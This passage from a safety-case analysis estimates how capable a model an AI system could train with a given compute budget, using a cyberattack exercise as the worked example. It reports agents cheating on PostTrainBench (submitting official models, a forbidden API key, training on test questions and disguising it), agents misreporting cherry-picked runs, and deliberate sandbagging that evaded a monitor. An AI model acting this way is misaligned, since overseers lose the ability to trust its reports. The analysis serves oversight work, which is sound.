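| STRM (November 2026) | about 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues (September 2026) | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a general model | 27 billion | 36.3% | 0.8% |

STRM, from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026), keeps TRM's basic network and length of training but simplifies how the network updates its state. The last two rows come from *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026). The comparison favours the small model because, like TRM, it trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, each in about a thousand altered copies, while Qwen had no special training. A network of this kind therefore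 needs more training for every new batch of puzzles. This makes it a weak general reasoner, but would hardly stop an AI that wants to solve one particular problem.

The best general models have long since overtaken these networks on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scores 31% alone and 54% with software that has it check and refine its answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that scores have sometimes nearly doubled from one model release to the next. But a training bound should compare models trained with the same compute, and at equal compute the specialised network still scores much higher.

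Chollet and colleagues also describe CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and uses no training data beyond the puzzle it is solving. It trains a new network for each puzzle, in about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1. An assessor who looked only for large training jobs wouldn't notice it.

### A chess engine for $43

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters entirely through self-play. The run took 2.5 days on eight rented consumer graphics cards and cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led to the recipe. The network played 3.25 million games, with an estimated 100 billion search steps. Each weight acts on up to 64 squares, so one evaluation takes about 0.8 billion operations. The run therefore took roughly $8\times10^{19}$ operations, many of them in 8-bit arithmetic.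 The company's $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough for more than a hundred such runs.

The resulting model reached 3,251 Elo, on a scale based on an older version of Stockfish, when it could search 100,000 positions per move, which Braun estimates takes less than five seconds. Without search it reached 1,658, so most of its strength depends on the compute available to run it. General language models are much weaker. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a personal website, lists GPT-6 Astra at 1996 based on 61 games and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867 based on 11. The scales differ and the games are few, but that can't explain a gap of more than 1,200 points.

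### Models for scientific data

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) also fits compute curves for a scientific task, predicting the forces on atoms. The curve was steeper for architectures with a richer representation of directions in space, so the better architecture's advantage grows with the budget, as it did for Transformers over LSTMs. The more specialised architectures also tend to use chips less efficiently, so the paper fits curves in training hours as well as FLOP. An assessor who converts chip time to FLOP at 40% utilisation would overestimate how much training such a model gets.

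Models that predict a protein's shape from its sequence depend heavily on one source of data. *SimpleFold* (2025) lists nine of them, including AlphaFold2 and ESMFold. All nine trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment, using entries from no later than May 2020. Designers can also reduce the compute these models need to run, though no such saving could have produced the archive. For example, *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) removes most of the steps whose compute grows with the cube of the protein's length, and remains more accurate than a smaller version that needs only slightly less compute to run.

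### What limits specialised models

More compute can even hurt a specialised model that has too little data. For Sudoku, researchers often train these small networks on only 1,000 puzzles. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM on that many, it solved 88.3% of new puzzles at its best point but only 77.3% by the end of the run, because it had begun to memorise the training set. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the number of layers cut accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Another small network, SFPRM, solved at most 73.6% when Glass and colleagues trained it on 1,000 puzzles, while its developers report 96.6% with 5,000.

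The quality of the data matters as much. TRM's original code made extra mazes by rotating and reflecting existing ones. When a maze had several equally short paths, the rotated or reflected answer sometimes used a different path from the one the test's tie-breaking rule would select. Training on these answers reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. With corrected answers, TRM reached 94.5%. An AI could make the same mistake regardless of its compute budget, and fixing it would take very little compute.

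In chess, a program can generate unlimited training data by playing games, because the rules determine who wins. An existing expert program can also score positions for a new model to learn from. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks with 9 to 270 million parameters that learned from positions scored by Stockfish, and the largest reached grandmaster level without search. Even with unlimited data, the gains from a training recipe can shrink. Braun found that further training would probably add only tens of Elo points, and suggests larger networks and deeper search during self-play as possible remedies.

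Chollet and colleagues make a similar point about general reasoning models. They think these models can reliably automate a task if their pretraining covered the relevant knowledge and the task gives a feedback signal that a program can check. They add that collecting such knowledge and building checkers is expensive, specialised work. TRM and Braun's chess engine needed no pretraining, but they still needed something to learn from.

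This limit is weak for hacking, because an AI can easily practise and check its own results. Much of that practice runs on ordinary processors and does not appear in a count of training FLOP. The limit is much stronger for skills that need laboratory experiments, but an AI may still find an archive of earlier measurements, as the designers of protein predictors did.

### The check

An assessor should divide each ability that the bound covers into steps, because the AI might use a specialised model for just one of them. For each step, the assessor should check whether the AI could get suitable data, a simulator or an automatic score, and whether anyone has fitted a scaling curve for that task.

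| Data, simulator or score within reach? | Curve fitted for the task? | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep the general ceiling, and explain why the AI couldn't create the data itself |
| Yes | Yes | Use the task's curve, corrected for better recipes and a larger running budget |
| Yes | No | Train specialised models with the full budget, or make no compute-based claim about this step |

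Dangerous skills in cybersecurity will mostly fall in the last row. The company with $10^{22}$ FLOP could copy Jones's method by building versions of "The Last Ones" with 4, 8 and 16 steps, training specialised models on each with several amounts of compute, and extrapolating to the full 32. Before relying on the result, it should check that extrapolating from the 4-step and 8-step results correctly predicts the 16-step ones. Spending the whole budget on one model costs about $21,000, so this is affordable, though the engineers' time would cost much more.

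The company's curve will probably be less regular than the one for Hex, because a longer attack may need kinds of skill that a shorter one doesn't, whereas a larger Hex board has the same rules. If the prediction for 16 steps fails, the company has no compute-based ceiling for specialised models on this exercise. It would then have to rely on the best results its engineers can get with the full budget, or prevent the AI from running training jobs at all. There is already some practical evidence for this worry, since AI agents have trained small models that beat the official versions on a single benchmark.

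## Comparing the bound with what AI agents have trained

The ceiling $U(C)$ assumes that the assessed AI trains models as skilfully as the best human developers. Agents' actual results give a limit from the other side, because any model that an agent has trained shows the least that is possible with its budget. Let $q_A(C)$ be the ability of the best model that agent $A$ could train with $C$ FLOP, and $o_A(C)$ the ability of the best one it has produced in tests. Then

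$$o_A(C)\;\le\; q_A(C)\;\le\; U(C).$$

If an agent's model scores above the assessor's estimate of $U(C)$, the estimate is too low and the assessor has to raise it. A score far below the estimate is harder to interpret, because either the agent lacks skill or the estimate is too high. Having good engineers train a model with the same budget would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The case for a bound based on skill

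When $U(C)$ is too high to be useful, an assessor may want to bound $q_A(C)$ directly. With such a skill-based bound, the assessor claims that this particular AI can't train a model of ability $X$ with $C$ FLOP, although a better trainer might. This is the narrow reading of the second premise.

A bound of this kind could be much tighter. The corrections for better recipes raised the year-long ceiling for a $1 million budget to the level of leading models, but an AI that regularly wastes its training runs would train far weaker models. The assessor can also measure skill fairly directly by giving the AI the full budget, asking it to train the best model it can, and testing the result.

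A skill-based bound has the disadvantage of expiring sooner than a compute bound. A compute bound can still hold after the developer replaces the assessed AI with a better engineer, as long as the new AI is no better than human experts and isn't a much stronger teacher. With a skill-based bound, the developer has to run new tests and set the bound again. A skill-based bound can also fail for the same AI if someone writes better software for running it.

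### Ten hours on one H100

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how well agents can post-train small language models. Each agent was given a base model, one benchmark to improve it on, and a single H100 for ten hours. This costs about $30, the smallest budget considered earlier. The agent could search the web, but it got no starter code, training data or settings. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, change the grading program or start from any other model. A second AI checked each run for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

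There were four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks, making 28 combinations. The table gives percentage scores averaged over the four models. "With examples" means that the base model got no extra training, only a few worked examples in its prompt.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base model | With examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official tuned models |
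|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
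| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The weighted average gives more weight to benchmarks where official tuning adds little to the score. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent at 23.2%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.6% and GPT-5.2 at 21.4%. These version 1 scores are from March 2026 and are not comparable with scores from the later version 1.2.

The best agent's lead over a prompt with examples comes entirely from function calling, writing correctly formed requests to another program. That benchmark adds about 5.5 points to the weighted average, and the other six together subtract about half a point. Much of what the agents achieved was probably teaching the models to answer in the right format. Before any agent trained it, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% that guessing would give. Rank and colleagues expect an agent to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily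 this way, and they expect that coming close to the official models will take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

The agents did much better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's tuned version scores 67%. An agent got SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, against 84% for the official release, and another run brought Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, against 31% for Google's version. Official post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours, but it has to produce a model that is good at many things, whereas the agents trained for a single test.

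For a training bound, the narrow results matter more than the average, since a dangerous model may need only one skill. They also show that an official model's score is a poor substitute for $a_m+\Delta_m(C)$, the most that further training could get out of a starting model. An assessor who tested Google's version of Gemma on function calling and assumed that ten more GPU-hours would add little would have underestimated the score by 22 points. The 89% needs some caution, because the public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them in some of its other runs. The checker is supposed to catch this, but Rank and colleagues warn that it can miss violations.

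### Signs that skill was the limit

Some of these agents would probably have gained very little from more compute. Agents reached 10% to 12% on average after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at about five hours, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but abandoned those runs because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

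Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost six hours of one run to a training job that timed out. Its task was to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python, starting from a score of zero. It began training on about 203,000 examples without first estimating the running time, which an experienced engineer would have done, and the job timed out with 38% of the work done. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, added a missing configuration file and reached 28.7%. A final job with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

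The agents also used only a few training methods. All relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, and only Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort revising data and settings.

This supports a skill-based bound for these agents, but skill was rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 9.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% a few months later. A bound based on Sonnet 4.5's score would have needed replacing twice within about half a year.

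### What the broken rules show about starting points

Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train Qwen3-1.7B and finally submitted Qwen's official tuned version as its own work. In an earlier trial with simpler instructions, Claude also downloaded a tuned model instead of training the base model.

Downloading an official tuned model is cheating in PostTrainBench, but it would be the sensible choice for an AI trying to obtain a capable model. The official models average 51.1%, more than twice what the best agent achieved by training. An unrestricted AI could start from one of them and spend its ten hours improving it. PostTrainBench therefore underestimates what the same agents could produce if they could start from any model, and the assessor should count both tuned and base models among those the AI could obtain.

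In another violation, an agent used a teacher model to generate training data. The agents had an OpenAI API key because some benchmarks need an OpenAI model to grade the answers. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with this key. Some hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway, using GPT-4o mini. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context. An assessor who searches a cluster for forgotten weights should also search for working API keys.

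Most violations involved test questions. In the later rounds of testing, the researchers counted 23 cases across five agents, 12 of them from Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems to make the copying harder to see. This cheating raises the score without making the model more capable, so measuring an AI's skill as a trainer requires grading its models on questions the AI could never have read.

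### Better software for the same agent

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench with OpenAI's scaffold but 7.7% with an open-source one, about the same as with no training.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect from organising the search better. In this system, the agent first lists options for the data sources, data processing, subject mixture and training settings. A fixed program runs each trial, so the agent doesn't have to rewrite the training code every time. The system records each combination tried and its score in each subject. The agent then proposes several new combinations, and a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials picks the one to run next.

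The new system was tested on six of the PostTrainBench benchmarks at once, with scores averaged over three subject areas, so its scores are not comparable with those above. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and Qwen3-1.7B as the model to train, the best earlier method scored 15.4 and the new system scored 41.1. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and Qwen3-4B as the model to train, the best earlier method scored 40.8 and the new system scored 53.8.

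The agent's underlying model was the same in each comparison. A skill-based bound using the earlier method would have estimated GPT-5.4's ability at little more than a third of its actual level. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so an AI with internet access could download it, and a capable agent without access might write something similar. The assessor would have to test the AI with the best scaffold available and leave a margin for better ones, which would make the bound less tight and so less attractive.

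An AI agent may also score low on purpose. Rank and colleagues cite experiments by Anthropic in which models deliberately did machine-learning work badly, and a monitoring AI that had been given no examples of such behaviour failed to detect it.

### Inventing a training method

A compute bound can still fail if the assessed AI invents a recipe far better than anything people have. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests how good agents are at such discoveries, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. In the test, an agent tries to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one. Its gain is then compared with that of a recent human-made method the agent has never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

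GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Compared at similar training times, and without the gains that Epoch ruled out, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

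Both agents also reported their results misleadingly. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest outcomes, although their notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report. Both agents presented the methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the work.

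Knowing about SDPO helped the agents less than one would expect. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out after Epoch had built the test. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and abandoned it. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These agents therefore also had difficulty carrying out a published method well.

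These results reduce the worry that an AI with a few thousand GPU-hours will find its own equivalent of the Transformer. They don't show that a model the agents trained would be weak, because the agents started from a strong method, and matching it is enough to produce a good model. The share of SDPO's gain measures invention, whereas a training bound concerns the model's total ability. SDPO is also only one human method, which is a narrow basis for judging invention in general.

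Agents can make smaller discoveries. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable cut it to 1.83 seconds by shrinking the images for part of the run. It also broke the rules, partly without realising it, and people had to regrade its solution by hand. Its saving of about 8% is much smaller than the 50-fold correction for better human recipes.

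### One researcher directing agents

In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a model that one researcher had built with AI agents in three and a half months. It specialises in code and has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that compute cost less than $10 million, including research, small experiments and the final run. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that the project used only public data, without distillation or synthetic data, and that the researcher and agents wrote the training software instead of using an existing pretraining framework.

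The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed errors. The researcher decided which ideas to try, judged which results to trust and stepped in when necessary. So this is evidence of what an expert can do with agents, and only indirectly of what agents could do alone. Mirendil said it had not reached fully autonomous self-improvement. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the company's founders had worked on mathematical reasoning and automated research at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the project could draw on unusual expertise.

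On seven code repositories published after its training, Mirendil-Base had a loss of 0.222 bits per byte, compared with 0.243 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model, 0.247 for Nemotron's and 0.193 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's result is less directly comparable because it has had post-training, and Mirendil-Base has an advantage over general models on this test because it was built for code. Nobody has yet shown how well Mirendil-Base does on programming tasks.

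Mirendil-Base's result is well under the compute ceiling. At the central rental price, $10 million buys $4.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, about half of what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. With the 50-fold correction for better recipes, the ceiling is $2.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP of effective compute, 25 times V4 Pro's. Mirendil-Base beat V4 Pro on new code, so its effective compute there was higher than V4 Pro's, and the ceiling is less than 25 times as high. The bound is roughly where a cautious one should be, above the best result so far but not absurdly far above it.

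字母榜 doubts that the barrier to training large models has fallen much. That is probably right for an escaped AI, because $10 million of chips is still hard to get. But a safety case that covers misuse has to account for a skilled person working with the assessed AI. For that threat, Mirendil-Base is direct evidence, and a skill-based bound measured on the AI alone would be too low.

The start-up Recursive gives its agents a larger part in choosing what to try. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model with 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, which a small team built from scratch in under four months. Recursive's automated research system proposes ideas, implements and tests them, and uses the results to decide what to do next. For example, it searched for an architecture that would run fast on a laptop, and it found a method of compressing the finished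 model with nearly half as many training steps as the team's usual method. Flint scores higher than comparable models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on several tests of programming by agents. Recursive gives no total for the training compute, so the result can't be compared with a ceiling. Flint's weights are public, so an AI that can download models could also start from it.

### Small models trained on agents' work

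Automated research has also helped train models that fit easily within the company's $10^{22}$ FLOP. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch on traces (step-by-step records of coding agents at work), without general pretraining and with a recipe that came partly from automated research. Chai then tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix in existing codebases. The model with 905 million parameters solved 34 tasks, and the one with 22.8 million, not counting the parameters that represent its vocabulary, solved 3.

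At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training the larger model would take about $10^{20}$ FLOP, or 70 H100-hours. The company's budget would cover roughly a hundred times as many tokens. The traces record the work of other AI agents, so an assessor should count the traces as a contribution from existing models, even though Chai describes the models as having no teacher.

This makes the assessed AI's own records more important. If it has tried thousands of practice attacks, the logs of its successful attempts are the same kind of data that Chai used. A small model trained on these logs may never match the AI's general ability, but it would take little compute to run and might become reliable at the steps that appear often in them. The company should store the logs where the AI can't collect them for training, or include a model trained on them in its tests.

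### How much to allow for the AI's skill

Agents wrote nearly all the code for Mirendil-Base, a large and competitive model, but Mirendil's researcher chose the ideas and decided which results to trust. In InnovationEval, agents made these decisions alone and made them badly. They pursued methods that had little effect and presented lucky runs as progress, and Fable 5 couldn't match a published method even when given the paper. Agents do better alone when the goal is narrow and the score is clear, as with function calling.

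The main danger to a compute bound is that agents working alone find better recipes. The evidence for this is modest so far. Agents saved 8% in one contest and achieved 15% of a human method's gain in another test. It seems reasonable to keep the 50-fold correction and add nothing for the AI's own inventions if the bound only has to last a month. That doesn't seem reasonable for a bound that has to last a year, because agents' scores on PostTrainBench rose so quickly.

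Fast improvement also limits how long a skill-based bound can stay valid. Suppose that the company's engineers can train a model to some level with a tenth of the compute that the assessed AI needs. If the AI's successors doubled their efficiency every three months (a rate invented for this example), they would close that gap in about ten months, and a twofold gap in three. A new scaffold could close much of such a gap far sooner, as the jump from 15.4 to 41.1 with GPT-5.4 suggests.

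A skill test would still be useful to the company. It could give its AI the full 7,000 GPU-hours in a sealed environment, with the best scaffold available, and ask it to train a model for a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Its engineers would do the same with an equal budget. If the AI's model scored higher, the company would have to raise its estimate of what expert trainers can achieve. If the engineers' model scored higher, the company should base the bound on their result and treat the gap between the scores as a margin that lasts until the model or scaffold changes.

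## Putting the bound together, with a worked example

Suppose an AI system fails a simulated network attack with 64 steps, twice as many as "The Last Ones". (The exercise is invented for this example.) The AI has $1 million, internet access and a paid account for the strongest closed models. The assessor has to judge whether the AI could train a model that completes the attack.

At the central price, $1 million buys $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The effective compute this provides depends on how the AI uses it, so the assessor calculates effective compute for each option, using DeepSeek's recipe for V4 Pro as the reference.

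### Four ways to spend the budget

The assessor also needs to convert effective compute into ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. The best open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scores 160 on the cyber version of the index. If a run the size of V4 Pro's also gives 160, then effective compute $C^*$ gives a score of

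$$I=160+6.5\,\ln\frac{C^*}{9.67\times10^{24}}.$$

This probably overstates what training from scratch can achieve, since GLM-5.3 leads the open models and V4 Pro may score lower. It also assumes that the slope for general ability holds for cybersecurity.

| Option | Basis | Effective compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the first | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary public recipe | Budget alone | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 1 | 140 |
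| From scratch, most efficient known recipe | 50-fold saving | $2.4\times10^{25}$ | 50 | 166 |
| Fine-tuning the best open-weight model | GLM-5.3 plus 6 points | $2.4\times10^{25}$ | 50 | 166 |
| Fine-tuning it on a stronger teacher's answers | Level with the best closed models | $5.3\times10^{25}$ | 110 | 171 |

The 6-point allowance in the third row is cautious because it is roughly the gap that OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning closed in biology but not in cybersecurity. The last row assumes that a student can match its teacher on a skill with checkable answers.

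The stronger teacher sets the bound, with 110 times the effective compute of the option in the first row and a score about 30 points higher. An assessor who considered only the first row would have concluded that the AI couldn't train a model as good as GPT-5.4, which scores 157. The size of the budget hardly matters in the last row because, by the earlier estimates, 800,000 reasoning traces and the training on them cost less than $100,000. An AI with a tenth of the money would have the same bound.

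### Counting each gain once

Multiplying all the published gains together counts some of them twice. Starting from $4.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, an assessor who applied factors of 50 for better recipes, 3 for a teacher, 10 for reasoning training and 16 for a year of catch-up progress would get $1.2\times10^{28}$ FLOP. That is more than 200 times the bound in the table, and much of the difference comes from the double counting.

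Catch-up rates come from comparing a new model with an older one of equal ability. If the new model learned from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, the comparison usually leaves out the teacher's compute, so the teacher's help looks like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A study of catch-up would record this as a roughly thirtyfold reduction in compute, so adding a separate factor for distillation would count the gain twice. MIRI's Aaron Scher deliberately included distilled models in the rates of 16 and 60 times a year, because existing models will by default help to train later ones. Those rates also include gains from better data and reasoning training.

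The assessor can avoid the overlap by dividing the gains by date. For progress up to the day the claim starts, they add up separate components or, better, test existing models. A single catch-up rate covers all progress after that day.

A teacher's help is also limited, so it shouldn't be treated as an unlimited multiplier. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a model reach known abilities with less compute but doesn't provide abilities beyond those of the largest models. The last row of the table therefore stops at 171, whether the student starts from open weights or from scratch.

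### Turning a margin into an expiry date

Next, the assessor plots the number of steps existing models complete against their scores, and extrapolates to estimate the score at which a model would complete all 64. Suppose, for illustration, that this score is 185, which is 14 points above the ceiling. The assessor then subtracts 5 points to allow for errors in the scores and for a student model that surpasses its teacher. The remaining 9 points correspond to a fourfold margin in effective compute.

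If the effective compute available for a fixed budget grows $g$-fold a year, a margin of $M$ lasts

$$t=\frac{\ln M}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

| Progress per year | What the rate describes | Fourfold margin | 100-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pretraining only, 2012 to 2023 | 15 months | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for all training | 7 months | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | Scher's median for catch-up | 6 months | 1.7 years |
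| 60 times | Scher's weighted average for catch-up | 4 months | 1.1 years |

The rate of progress is the least certain input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, and the rate of progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in its result. All the other inputs together account for 24%. The median of 16 looks more robust than the average of 60. When Scher removed two influential models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the median stayed at 16 but the average fell from 57 to 44.

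Because a teacher sets this bound, the assessor can also check how fast teachers improve. OpenAI's models went from 162 on the cyber index in April (GPT-5.5) to 171 by October (GPT-6 Astra). This gain of 9 points in about six months matches the 16-fold rate and would use up the whole margin.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. If progress is twice as fast, any margin lasts half as long. Scher's data end in 2025, so a cautious assessor would halve the four months in the bottom row to two.

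The ceiling is less sensitive. A 120-fold saving, which Magic measured on computer science papers, would raise the score for training from scratch from 166 to 172. Buying chips at the lowest advertised price would alone raise it to 173. Both together would raise it to 179, only 6 points below the threshold, so the claim should state a limit on FLOP as well as dollars.

### Whether experiments limit AI researchers

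How long a margin lasts depends on whether AI systems can speed up algorithmic research without more chips. New training methods need testing, and tests use compute. If compute for experiments limits progress, adding millions of AI researchers would speed it up only to a limited extent.

Both sides use a standard formula from economics:

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

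Here $Y$ is the pace of progress, $K$ is the compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The parameter $\rho$ describes how well labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative, adding labour alone can raise the pace of progress only up to a limit. With $\alpha=0.5$ and today's values of $K$, $L$ and $Y$ set to 1, this limit is $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's pace.

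| $\rho$ | Top speed, compared with today | Life of a 100-fold margin at that speed, if it lasts 1.7 years today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 10 months |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 3.5 months |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 19 days |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 6 days |

An earlier Epoch AI post made the sceptical case by taking $\rho$ from other industries. With the value for American manufacturing, about −0.4, AI research could go at most six times faster, and would slow down again as ideas got harder to find. If the sceptics are right, runaway progress is less of a worry, but a safety margin would still last for months instead of years.

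Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that $\rho$ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that their number is fixed. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow.

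Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more compute per researcher. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute, and if it is below 1, compute sets a limit.

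Whitfill and Wu's 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured. They found a $\sigma$ of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, so there would be no limit on how fast research could go. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments that the compute could run, $\sigma$ was indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

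Research could also have a top speed for other reasons. A reply to the forum version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that more compute always helps, while the benefit of more labour levels off at a point that hardly depends on compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments must wait for the results of others, and that large teams need ways to avoid repeating each other's work. If each round of experiments takes a week, a two-month claim allows about eight rounds, however many agents take part.

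For the AI's own research, the sceptical view seems closer to the truth, because experiments and the final run share one budget. If each experiment uses 1% of the $1 million, or $10,000, fifty of them use half the money. But the bound in the table depends on teachers and open models from large developers, who have far more compute, so the dispute affects the bound mainly through what those developers achieve.

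The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite limited compute, software alone raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Ho, who expects compute to be a strong limit, gives something like 15% for a similar event. At a pace of 100,000-fold a year, the fourfold margin would last about six weeks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by 15%, and that the recent figure is about 9% and rising. An assessor can't rule out a large acceleration on this evidence, so the claim needs conditions under which it expires early.

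### Wording the claim

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threshold | System A cannot train a model that completes all 64 steps of the exercise |
| Dates | From 5 December 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Budget | At most $1 million and $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP over the whole period, including failed runs and the production of training data |
| Running allowance | One billion tokens across all attempts, with any software that is public on the start date |
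| Weights and teachers | Any public weights and any commercial model available on the start date, but not A's own weights |
| Confidence | A stated probability that the claim is true, with the main reason for doubt |

The claim should lapse early if any of these things happen:

- A new open or commercial model scores above 176 on the cyber index, or completes 48 of the 64 steps.
- Someone publishes a recipe that needs 240 times less compute than V4 Pro's, which would bring training from scratch to about the same score.
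- A obtains a larger budget, its own weights, an unreleased model or restricted data.

The 48 steps are a judgement about how much warning the assessor wants. The clauses on software and restricted data respond to two of the gains from outside the model that Goemans and colleagues (2026) describe. They mention a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini by combining its own answers in a better way. They also warn that a developer can't easily test what a model could do with material it doesn't have, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities.

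A new closed model could easily end this claim before its two months are up, so the assessor should have the tests ready to run on the day of a release.

### Reviewing someone else's bound

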